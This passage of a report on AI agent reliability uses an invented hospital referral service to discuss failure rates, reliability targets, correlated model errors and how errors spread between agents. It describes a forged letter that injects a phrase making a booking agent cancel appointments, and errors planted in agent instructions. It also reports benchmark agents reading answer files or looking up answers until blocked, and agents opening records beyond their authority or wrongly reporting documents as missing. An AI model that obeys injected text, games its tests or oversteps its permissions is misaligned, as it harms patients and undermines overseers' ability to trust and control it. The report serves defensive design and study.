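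The 51% share is also open to question. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the most severe, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved "invalid inference", its category for bad model output. The two studies measure different things. A cloud provider can tell when its own servers fail but seldom knows whether a customer's referral went to the right clinic, and an unnoticed fault is unlikely to get a high severity rating.

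Chen and colleagues do support the point about detection. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. This may be partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors also raised more false alarms for the AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%, and making them more sensitive would add to these.

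### Other ways of sorting failures

Paul and Nandy sort failures by the part of the system where they begin. Pan and colleagues use four levels, which tell the hospital more about what kind of control it needs:

- A technical component fails when, for example, the letter reader misreads a date. The remedy is better validation and monitoring of that component.
- An operational loop fails when an agent's individual outputs look plausible but it picks the wrong tool, skips a check or retries without end. It needs limits and stopping rules.
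- Agentic conduct fails when an agent goes beyond what it may do, for example by opening records without authority. The hospital needs permissions that the agent cannot change.
- A network or its governance fails when the connections between agents spread or hide errors. The hospital needs independent checks, and perhaps a different arrangement of the agents.

One incident can involve several levels. If the booking agent misreads a date, keeps retrying and cancels another patient's appointment to make room, the first three levels have failed. Fixing only the misreading would not stop the agent from cancelling appointments for other reasons. Most of Paul and Nandy's failure modes belong to the first two levels. They deliberately leave out organisational causes, such as too few engineers on call, so their shares are of little use for assessing governance. Pan and colleagues cover governance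 but do not estimate how common failures are at each level.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 failure modes in seven software frameworks in which language-model agents work together. In 1,642 recorded runs, problems in system design, such as agents repeating finished work, made up 44.2% of failures. Misalignment between agents, as when one withholds information that another needs, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of the result made up 23.5%. The shares differ in the paper's other samples. The runs were benchmark tasks, which end too soon for an index to go out of date or a supplier to change a model, so slow faults like those Paul and Nandy found would rarely appear.

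The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied worked towards a shared goal. The hospital's booking agent and the insurer's approval agent serve different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement in more than 2,500 runs across 488 invented scenarios, giving each agent private documents and tools, and found 20 failure modes. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents also reported documents as missing when another agent had them. One, working on a competition law case, listed an expert's report as "not provided" without contacting the agent that held it.

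The insurer's agent could likewise refuse payment over a "missing" test result that the hospital has. It might also accept a wrong diagnosis in the hospital's record and approve the wrong treatment. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant unless the rules of the exchange enforce checks. The hospital should therefore not count the insurer's approval as a second opinion when it estimates how quickly errors will be found.

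### From counts to rates

The hospital cannot tell from these shares how often a failure will happen. Outdated indexes caused 16 of the 150 incidents, but nobody knows how many indexes were in use without causing an incident, or for how long. Without that information, called the exposure, the hospital cannot convert the count into a rate.

Failure counts can mislead when they aren't adjusted for use. Of the four companies in the self-driving car data, Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Pony AI had the fewest, only 43, but its rate was nearly three times Waymo's. At Microsoft, the number of incidents after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the arrival of millions of users. Anyone who saw only the count might conclude that the service had become ten times less reliable.

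Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to learn what kinds of failure exist, but not to calculate rates. The hospital can do the same with the 150 incidents and calculate rates from its own records. Suppose one clinic sends 3,000 letters and reports 30 misreadings, while another sends 200 and reports 10. The first has three times as many errors, but its rate is 1% and the other's is 5%, so staff should start at the smaller clinic. For the booking agent, errors would be divided by the number of bookings it attempts or the number of times it uses the calendar. Each record should also include the versions in use at the time.

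### Why attacks need a separate list

Suppose one letter in a million contains an odd phrase that makes the booking agent cancel appointments. At 10,000 letters a day, this would happen by accident about once every 100 days. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every letter they send, so its rarity in ordinary letters no longer limits how often appointments are cancelled. Prompt injection works this way because the attacker chooses the text.

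Incident records are a poor guide to which failures matter most. Three of Paul and Nandy's 23 failure modes resemble attacks: poisoned search material, bypassed safety measures and agents gaining extra permissions through tools. Each accounted for six incidents, or 4.0% of the total. A hospital that ranked failure modes by frequency would put ten others ahead of these three, although a single new technique could make any of the three common within days.

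The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, takes this view in its non-binding guidance of February 2026. It believes the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident cannot be quantified from historical data or modelling, and asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how readily someone could use a weakness. Before a product goes on sale, manufacturers can assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment. If a hired tester has exploited a weakness, manufacturers should expect it to become easier for real attackers to exploit over the product's life.

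The FDA recommends a security risk assessment alongside the safety risk assessment, with a way to pass risks from one to the other. The two assessments have to stay connected because a control for one kind of risk can create another. For example, a rule that blocks every suspicious letter might keep attackers out but delay care for an urgent patient whose doctor writes in an unusual way.

The hospital can sort attacks by severity as before, then by how little access and skill they require. Forging a referral letter requires very little of either. Tampering with a release of the gateway is harder, but the compromise of LiteLLM showed that it is possible, and it could affect the hospital and the insurer at once.

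### The hospital's ranking

The table applies both rules to the referral service, using invented frequencies and shares. It uses the 4.2-day average for the silent faults in the letter reader and the approval agent. The outage lasts two hours, including the 12 minutes it takes to detect.

| Rank | Failure | Severity | Can staff undo it? | Events a year | Referrals affected per event | Referrals affected per year |
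|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter reader silently omits warning symptoms | Catastrophic | Not if treatment starts too late | 2 | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| 2 | Booking agent cancels other patients' appointments | Catastrophic | Yes, until the appointment date | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Classifier marks every referral urgent for a day | Critical | Mostly, by sorting again | 1 every 2 years | 10,000 | 5,000 |
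| 4 | Approval agent wrongly refuses 1% of payments | Critical | Mostly, on appeal | 2 | 420 | 840 |
| 5 | Hosted model or gateway stops | Marginal | Yes, by clearing the backlog | 12 | 833 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Letter reader misspells 1% of street names | Negligible | Yes | Constant | 100 a day | 36,500 |
| Attack A | Forged letter makes the booking agent cancel appointments | Catastrophic | Yes, until the appointment date | No estimate | Depends on the agent's access | No estimate |
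| Attack B | Someone tampers with a gateway release | Catastrophic | Not if treatment starts too late | No estimate | Up to 10,000 a day | No estimate |

The ranking of outages is the most disputed. They affect more referrals than any other accidental failure except misspelt streets, and in the Microsoft data, slow or failed services appear to cause most of the severe incidents. Outages rank fifth here only because clerks book urgent patients by telephone while the system is down. If the clerks could not keep up, an outage could cause catastrophic, irreversible delays, and outages would rank first.

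Which failure ranks second depends on values. The rule puts 100 cancelled appointments a year above 5,000 referrals in the wrong queue, because a cancellation could lead to a patient's death. However, many of the cancelled appointments would be routine, and truly urgent patients could come to harm in a queue where every case is marked urgent. Bowles argued that nobody can compare such failures without deciding how much of one harm to accept in order to avoid a given amount of another. FMEA and incident data can't provide that figure, so the hospital's managers have to choose it, preferably with doctors and patients.

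Silent omission of symptoms keeps its rank even if the 5% estimate is far too high, because the ranking puts severity and reversibility ahead of the number of cases. People who follow the car handbook's order might still prefer to spend the effort on preventing the omission rather than detecting it faster. They have a good case where the hospital controls the cause, as it does with its own prompt.

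The ranking of the two attacks depends on who might want to carry them out. The forged letter comes first under the rule because a person with a grudge could send one today. A criminal group able to tamper with the gateway would probably prefer to do that, because it would affect every hospital using the gateway.

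## Setting reliability targets that can be checked

The hospital's ranking puts lost warning symptoms first, but staff also need to know how many the service may lose before it fails its requirement. No test could show that a service will never lose one, although managers might prefer to require that. They can instead decide how much harm they would tolerate and use that to set a limit on lost symptoms that staff can check by counting.

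Suppose one letter in ten mentions a warning symptom, which makes 1,000 a day and 365,000 a year. Suppose also that one in 100 patients whose warning goes missing comes to lasting harm, because someone notices the delay in the other cases. If the managers will tolerate at most one such patient a year, the whole service may lose 100 warnings a year, or one in 3,650. They then divide the 100 among the places where a warning can go missing:

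| Cause | Lost warnings allowed a year |
|---|---|
| Letter reader omits the symptom in normal operation | 40 |
| Urgency classifier ignores the symptom | 20 |
| Booking agent offers an appointment that is too late | 10 |
| A change by the model's supplier makes the letter reader silently worse | 30 |

Adding allowances like this does not understate the total failure rate, even when the failures are related. A referral that fails at two steps is counted twice, so the true total is lower than the sum.

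The table also shows which targets are unrealistic. The silent fault in the hospital's ranking spoils 500 letters a day, so it would use up its yearly allowance of 30 in 86 minutes. With two such faults a year, staff would have to stop each one within 43 minutes, but the incidents in Paul and Nandy took an average of 4.2 days to detect. The letter reader is allowed to lose 40 warnings a year, but if it missed 1% of them, it would lose 3,650. The hospital therefore needs a second safeguard, such as a simple program that searches every letter for warning words and alerts a nurse if it finds any in a letter for which the reader recorded no warnings. If that costs too much, the managers have to accept more harm and put the new figure in writing.

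### Availability in a chain

When five services run in series, the chain works only while all five do. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, the chain is available 0.999⁵ = 99.5% of the time. It is down for about 44 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single service. To keep the chain at 99.9%, each service would need to be available 99.98% of the time, which allows less than two hours of downtime a year.

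Assuming that the services fail independently carries little risk in this calculation, because 44 hours is close to the worst case. If all five always failed together, the chain would be down for only 8.8 hours. The assumption is much riskier for backups, because one shared fault can stop both the main service and its replacement.

The hospital should count the items on its dependency map instead of the steps, since one outage of the hosted model stops three steps at once. The five items are the hosted model, the gateway, the calendar software, the hospital's own servers and the insurer's system. If the clerks can cope with 20 hours of outages a year, equal shares would give each item four hours, or about 99.95% availability. If the model's supplier offers only 99.9%, the model could be down for 8.8 of the 20 hours. The other four items would then get 2.8 hours each and need about 99.97%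 availability.

A yearly percentage doesn't limit the length of any one outage. All 8.8 hours could come in a single day and hold up 3,650 referrals. If a tenth of referrals are urgent, about 42 urgent patients arrive every hour, and booking them by telephone at six minutes each would occupy more than four clerks. The hospital should therefore also set a maximum length for a single outage, say two hours, based on how long it can spare those clerks.

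### Correctness over several steps and several runs

Errors build up along a chain in the same way. If each of the five steps is 99% correct, errors are independent and any error spoils the referral, then 95.1% of referrals (0.99⁵) are free of errors. About 490 of the 10,000 daily referrals contain an error. To reduce that to 100, each step would have to be 99.8% correct.

Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that failures are independent, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Three of the hospital's steps share a model, so the true number of failed referrals probably lies between 100, if the same referrals fail at every step, and 490, if failures are independent. A lower number would not be entirely good news, because the later steps would be repeating earlier mistakes. The 99% must also come from realistic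 tests. A booking agent that is 99% correct on perfect records may do worse on the records that the letter reader produces.

Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a patient needs eight weekly treatments and the booking agent makes each booking in a separate run. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight succeed only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). For 99% of such patients to get all eight appointments, each run would have to succeed 99.87% of the time. Pan and colleagues call success in every one of *k* runs all-of-*k* success. They count a run as successful only if it also leaves the stored data correct and damages nothing else.

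The 43% figure assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. An agent could also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and always failing on the tenth, in which case 90% of tasks would pass all eight runs. Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, fewer than 2% of tasks would have passed all six of METR's usual runs. An average success rate therefore cannot replace repeated runs of the same task.

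### Twelve measures of reliability

The consistency score described earlier, (2*p* − 1)², is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
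| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools break, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, divided by normal accuracy |
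| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
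| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke one |

The researchers repeated each task, wrote five rewordings of it, and made 20% of tool calls fail. They also changed formats, for example from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked whether it had broken any rules. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

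The same Princeton researchers' *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists results for 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent with 27.6% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.76, the same as one with 46.7% accuracy. The hospital should not write the overall reliability score into a contract, because an agent can score fairly well while failing most of its tasks.

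The separate measures are more useful. Rewording cut accuracy by 4% to 24%, depending on the agent, so the hospital should test the letter reader on differently worded letters. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their logs harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer ways of solving a task. The most compliant agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. At that rate, the booking agent would break a rule about 100 times a day, though the benchmark's rules and tasks differ from the hospital's.

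Later results have not changed the main finding. The final version of the study added models released up to mid-2026, all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. But on the general assistance benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the hospital could buy now.

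The researchers also corrected their measurements. Their first consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Some agents could also open a file containing the correct answers or look them up on public websites, so the researchers blocked both routes. The hospital should likewise keep the correct records for its test letters where the letter reader cannot access them.

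Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two equally accurate systems can fail in different ways. Suppose two letter readers are both 97% accurate, but one fails only on faxed letters and the other fails unpredictably. The hospital can send every fax to a clerk, but it can't do the same for the second reader's errors because it doesn't know which letters to send. One objection is that accuracy will eventually make separate reliability measures unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that none exists.

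### Why a 50% time horizon is not a target

Developers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes successfully half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert takes, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A clerk takes six minutes to book an appointment, so the hospital might conclude that the booking agent is more than capable of the task.

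A 50% success rate would leave 5,000 referrals a day unfinished or wrong, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Metavert gives the same model a horizon of only 70 minutes at 80% success. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling, gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about one minute at 98% success and 20 seconds at 99%. These two figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR (2026) explains that its tasks are too few and too imperfect to fit a 99% horizon. It also warns that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at 98% success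 or more.

Gains in a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate may not bring equal gains at higher success rates. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4, from 49 to 70 minutes. The margins of error are too wide to draw a conclusion from two models, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over a longer period.

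Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so a rise in the horizon within that range means little. They recommend looking at the whole success curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could also move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the estimated speed of progress hardly changes.

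An operating target for the hospital sets a success rate for a specific task, such as booking an appointment in its calendar. Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show whether an agent meets that target, because it gives the length of tasks the agent can complete at a fixed success rate. METR's tasks also differ from the hospital's. They are mostly programming, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen.

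### Targets for each level of severity

Rabanser and colleagues weight broken rules by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average weight of violations. If one booking agent breaks a low-severity rule in 1% of bookings and another breaks a high-severity rule in 0.25%, both have a risk of 0.0025. But at 10,000 bookings a day, the first agent makes 100 minor mistakes, while the second might cancel 25 strangers' appointments.

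The weights imply that four minor violations are as bad as one severe one, which few doctors would accept. Larger weights for severe harm would help, but someone would still have to choose them, and many small improvements could still offset a rare disaster. Aviation avoids this by setting a separate limit for each class of failure, with catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. The hospital can do the same, here with invented limits:

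| Severity | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A warning symptom goes missing | 100 a year |
| Catastrophic | The booking agent cancels another patient's appointment | 10 a year |
| Critical | A referral joins the wrong queue, or the insurer wrongly refuses payment | 10 a day |
| Marginal | An outage delays referrals | 20 hours a year, and two hours at a time |
| Negligible | The letter reader makes a harmless mistake, such as a misspelt street | 100 a day |

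The service meets its target only if it stays within every limit. Fewer misspelt streets cannot make up for an eleventh cancelled appointment.

### When passing a case to a person counts as success

A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for a family funeral. The chatbot wrongly replied that he could claim the discount after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot could have done its job without answering, by passing the question to a member of staff.

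The hospital should count a transfer as a success only if it had a good reason, such as an illegible page, and a clerk dealt with the letter in time. If an urgent letter waits two days in the clerks' queue, the service has failed, even if the transfer was justified. Staff should also report correct, transferred and wrong letters separately, so that nobody can improve the success rate by transferring more.

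The letter reader has to choose which letters to transfer, and its confidence ratings help only if they are calibrated and also discriminate between right and wrong letters. Ratings are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the letters rated at 90% are correct. They discriminate if wrong letters get lower ratings than right ones. A reader that rated every letter at 97% would be perfectly calibrated if 97% of them were correct, but its ratings would not show which letters were wrong.

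To meet its requirement, the letter reader must include at least 180 of its 280 daily misreadings among the 500 letters it may transfer. Choosing 500 letters at random would catch only 14. Choosing them at random from the 2,000 handwritten letters, which contain most of the errors, would catch about 50. Catching 180 would require confidence ratings with a discrimination score of at least about 0.8, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

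No agent in the Princeton tracker reaches that level. The scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest scores. The hospital's reader might do better, since success at reading letters may be easier to judge than success on the benchmark tasks, but the hospital should measure this before it relies on the ratings. Calibration has improved more than discrimination in recent models, so an agent's ratings may roughly reflect how often it fails without showing which tasks it fails.

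Transfers also take staff time. At six minutes each, 500 transfers a day take 50 hours, the work of about seven clerks. If the ratings were useless, the hospital would have to transfer about 6,400 letters to catch 180 misreadings, which would take 640 hours. Clerks also make mistakes, so the hospital should include their errors in the total.

For harmless errors, staff time can determine the cut-off. If a clerk's check takes six minutes and correcting a misreading takes two hours, transferring a letter saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds 6/120, or 5%. The reader should therefore transfer any letter it rates below 95%. This works only if the ratings are calibrated. The method is unsuitable for warning symptoms, because staff time does not measure the harm to a patient.

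### What to ask of the model's supplier

The hospital can now use these targets as specific demands in its contract with the model's supplier. Service terms differ between suppliers and price plans, and suppliers revise them, so the hospital has to compare its needs with the terms in force when it signs.

| Subject | What the hospital needs | What to check in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9%, with no outage longer than two hours | Whether slow replies, error messages and planned maintenance count as downtime, and whether the supplier measures by month or by year |
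| Notice of changes | 60 days, enough to test a new version and switch to it | Whether notice covers only the withdrawal of a model or also changes to its filters and settings |
| Version pinning (the right to stay on one version) | The same version until the hospital has tested its replacement | How long the supplier keeps old versions, and what it may change without giving the version a new name |
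| Output quality | Stable results on an agreed set of test letters | Whether the supplier promises anything about the content of replies, and what the hospital may do if results get worse |

Claude Code kept responding in spring 2026 while the quality of its work fell, so a promise of 99.9% uptime would have given customers no grounds for a claim. When a supplier misses its uptime target, it usually credits the customer's bill, but the credit is unlikely to cover overtime for the customer's clerks.

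Version pinning would protect the hospital from a new model that writes "none reported" in an empty box. It would not have prevented the faults that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, because those were in the infrastructure that ran the models. The hospital therefore also needs some agreement on quality.

A supplier has good reason to refuse to promise that its system will read 99% of letters correctly, since the hospital writes the prompt and the doctors write the letters. It could more reasonably agree to have the system tested regularly on a fixed set of letters. If the score fell by more than an agreed amount, the supplier would have to investigate, restore the earlier version if it could, and let the hospital end the contract without a penalty.

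If the supplier will neither announce model changes nor let the hospital stay on a fixed version, the hospital is unlikely to keep within its allowance of 30 warnings lost to unannounced changes. It could run an openly available model on its own computers, which would let it control the version but also make it responsible for uptime. Or it could keep the hosted model for names, addresses and routine details and have nurses check the letters for warning symptoms, which would take 167 hours of nursing time a day at one minute a letter.

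## Stopping one failure from spreading or striking everywhere at once

Contracts and targets reduce the number of failures, but some will still happen, so the hospital needs to limit how many patients each one affects. The right measures depend on how the failure reaches several components. In a cascade, it passes from one component to others that depend on it. In the "none reported" fault, for example, the letter reader's new wording makes the urgency classifier mark every referral as urgent, and the booking agent then gives the urgent slots to whoever comes first. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once because they share a weakness or a supplier. For example, when the hosted model goes down, the letter reader, the booking agent and the insurer's approval agent all stop, although none of them passed a failure to the others.

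Engineers contain a cascade with barriers between components, such as a check on each record or a limit on how long one program waits for another. Barriers do little against a common cause, because every component already has the fault. The hospital then needs an alternative that doesn't share the weakness, such as a model from another company or a clerk with a telephone. A bad update to the hosted model may require both barriers and an alternative, because it can make two agents worse on the same day and their errors can then spread to later steps.

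### Why two models are not twice as safe

Suppose the hospital keeps a second model as a backup, and each model fails on 1% of referrals. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 0.01% of referrals (0.01 × 0.01), or one a day. If half of each model's failures instead have a shared cause, such as a style of handwriting that neither can read, that cause alone makes both fail on 0.5% of referrals, or 50 a day.

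Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a general formula for this situation:

share of cases on which all *m* models fail = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *a*^*m*

Here *π* is the share of cases in which the shared cause occurs, and *a* is each model's failure rate on the rest. In the hospital example, both are about 0.5%.

| Failed referrals a day | If failures are independent | If half share a cause |
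|---|---|---|
| Both of two models fail | 1 | About 50 |
| All three of three models fail | 1 every 100 days | About 50 |
| At least one of two models fails | 199 | About 150 |

Adding a third model hardly helps, because the total cannot fall below *π*. If even one failure in a hundred is shared, joint failures double from one a day to two.

The last row describes a chain, where assuming that failures are independent is too pessimistic, as in the availability calculation. The same assumption is far too optimistic for a backup.

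A backup also takes over only when something detects that the main model has failed. An outage is easy to detect, but a misread letter that produces a normal-looking record is not. The hospital could instead have both models read every letter and send any disagreement to a clerk. With half the failures shared, only one model would be wrong on about 100 letters a day, and the comparison would catch all of these. Both would be wrong on another 50, and the comparison would miss those where they gave the same wrong answer.

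### How often different programs and models fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

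The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line.

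Supporters of multi-version software disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that extra versions might add less reliability than the theory predicted, not that they were useless, and had cautioned that other programs might behave differently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs, across languages and agent systems, drew a circle through three points when the specification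 asked for the smallest circle that contained them.

Voting still helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures, while groups of three that followed the majority averaged 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting therefore protected well against one poor program but much less against a mistake that several programs shared.

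Hospitals are more likely to combine ready-made models than to commission several programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models tested on questions with up to ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

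If the 60% figure applied to the hospital's letters, the two readers would give the same wrong record for 30 of the 50 letters that both misread. Comparing their records would cut undetected errors from 100 a day to 30, and clerks would spend 12 hours a day checking about 120 disagreements at six minutes each. Exact matches might be rarer than this, because a letter can be misread in more ways than a question with four options. But when both readers overlook a warning symptom, they leave the same box empty, so the comparison would miss every omission they share.

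Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even when the employers used different models. Random rankings would have excluded about 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates. Similar models could also lead several insurers to refuse the same patient.

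The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so the hospital cannot use it to estimate how often that happens. Chen measured joint failure directly by testing 67 AI models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how similarly each pair of AI models erred underestimated this rate at about 2.3%, because similarity between pairs does not determine how often a larger group fails together.

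Seventeen questions is a small number, and the margin of error runs from 3% to 8%. An automatic marker compared the answers with a key, so a mistake in the key would also look like a failure by all 67 models. The form of the question mattered a great deal. At least one model got each question right in a multiple-choice science test, but when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the questions, every model got the same ten wrong. Reading a referral letter is closer to the version with written answers.

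Chen also tested majority voting within 455 groups of three models. On the harder test, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best model, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. The hospital should therefore send disagreements to a clerk instead of settling them by vote.

The hospital can estimate its own *π*, which none of these experiments can supply, by running both readers on the same 2,000 letters for which staff already know the correct records. Both readers would probably fail together on none of the letters if their failures were independent, and on about ten if half the failures shared a cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating such measurements whenever a model changes. It warns that using models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping data. It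 cites an experiment in which mixing models gave less than half the improvement that independence would predict. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

### How an error travels between agents

In a cascade, later components may treat an early mistake as fact. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks for building teams of AI agents by planting one error in the first agent's instructions. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

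Where an error began strongly affected how far it spread. In two frameworks where a manager agent coordinates workers, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. In the referral service, the letter reader has the most influence because every later step uses its record. A check there protects more of the service than the same check after booking.

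These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, since agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. A bare false claim sent as a normal message reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings, but the claim did so in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks when it was presented as company policy.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model from the study of epidemics. An error should grow at first when:

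*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

*β* is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one other agent in a round of messages, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it. *ρ* is calculated from the map of who reads whose messages. If five agents all read one another, *ρ* is 4. With the values the researchers estimated for teams of this kind, *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025, the left side is 1.48, so the error should spread quickly.

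The model matched the observed spread closely, but the researchers had fitted its values to the same kind of observations, so the match does not show that it would predict the spread in a new system. The condition is also of little use to the hospital, because in a one-way chain such as the referral service, *ρ* is zero and the formula never predicts growth, yet an error in the first step can still reach the last. Even without the formula, the hospital can conclude that agents should read only the messages they need and should have a way to discard a false claim.

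The study's proposed defence breaks each message into separate claims and compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and returns them to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it checks all uncertain claims, checks only those from influential agents, or checks none and passes them on with a warning. The planted error did not reach the final result in at least 89% of runs. The hospital could similarly compare each symptom in the record with the original letter. It could also give the booking agent the letter itself, so the agent doesn't rely entirely on the reader's summary.

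### Faults that remain after the repair

Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, distinguishes two kinds of spread. When several components fail only because a shared part is broken, they recover once someone repairs that part. But a component may also incorporate the fault, and it then stays faulty after the repair. If the hospital retrains its urgency classifier on a month of referral records with missing symptoms, the classifier may learn to overlook urgent cases, and repairing the letter reader will not undo that. Staff should therefore trace what else has used the bad records, including training data and appointments already booked.

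Russo's model concerns AI agents that write code. Two proposed changes to a program can pass a fault between them if they are open at the same time and alter the same file. The model is:

*R* = *q* × *κ*

A fault crosses from one change to another with probability *q*, and from a change it has just infected it can reach *κ* further changes on average. Each faulty change therefore infects *R* = *qκ* further changes on average. If *R* stays below 1, the fault dies out. In the simplest version of the model, one fault affects 1/(1 − *R*) changes in total on average, which is two when *R* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small increase in *q* can therefore do far more harm when *R* is already close to 1.

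Russo calculated *κ* from 33,105 changes that AI agents had submitted to 2,731 public software projects. Under the model, a fault in 13 of these projects would keep spreading even if it crossed only one link in twenty. Those 13 projects received 42.5% of the changes.

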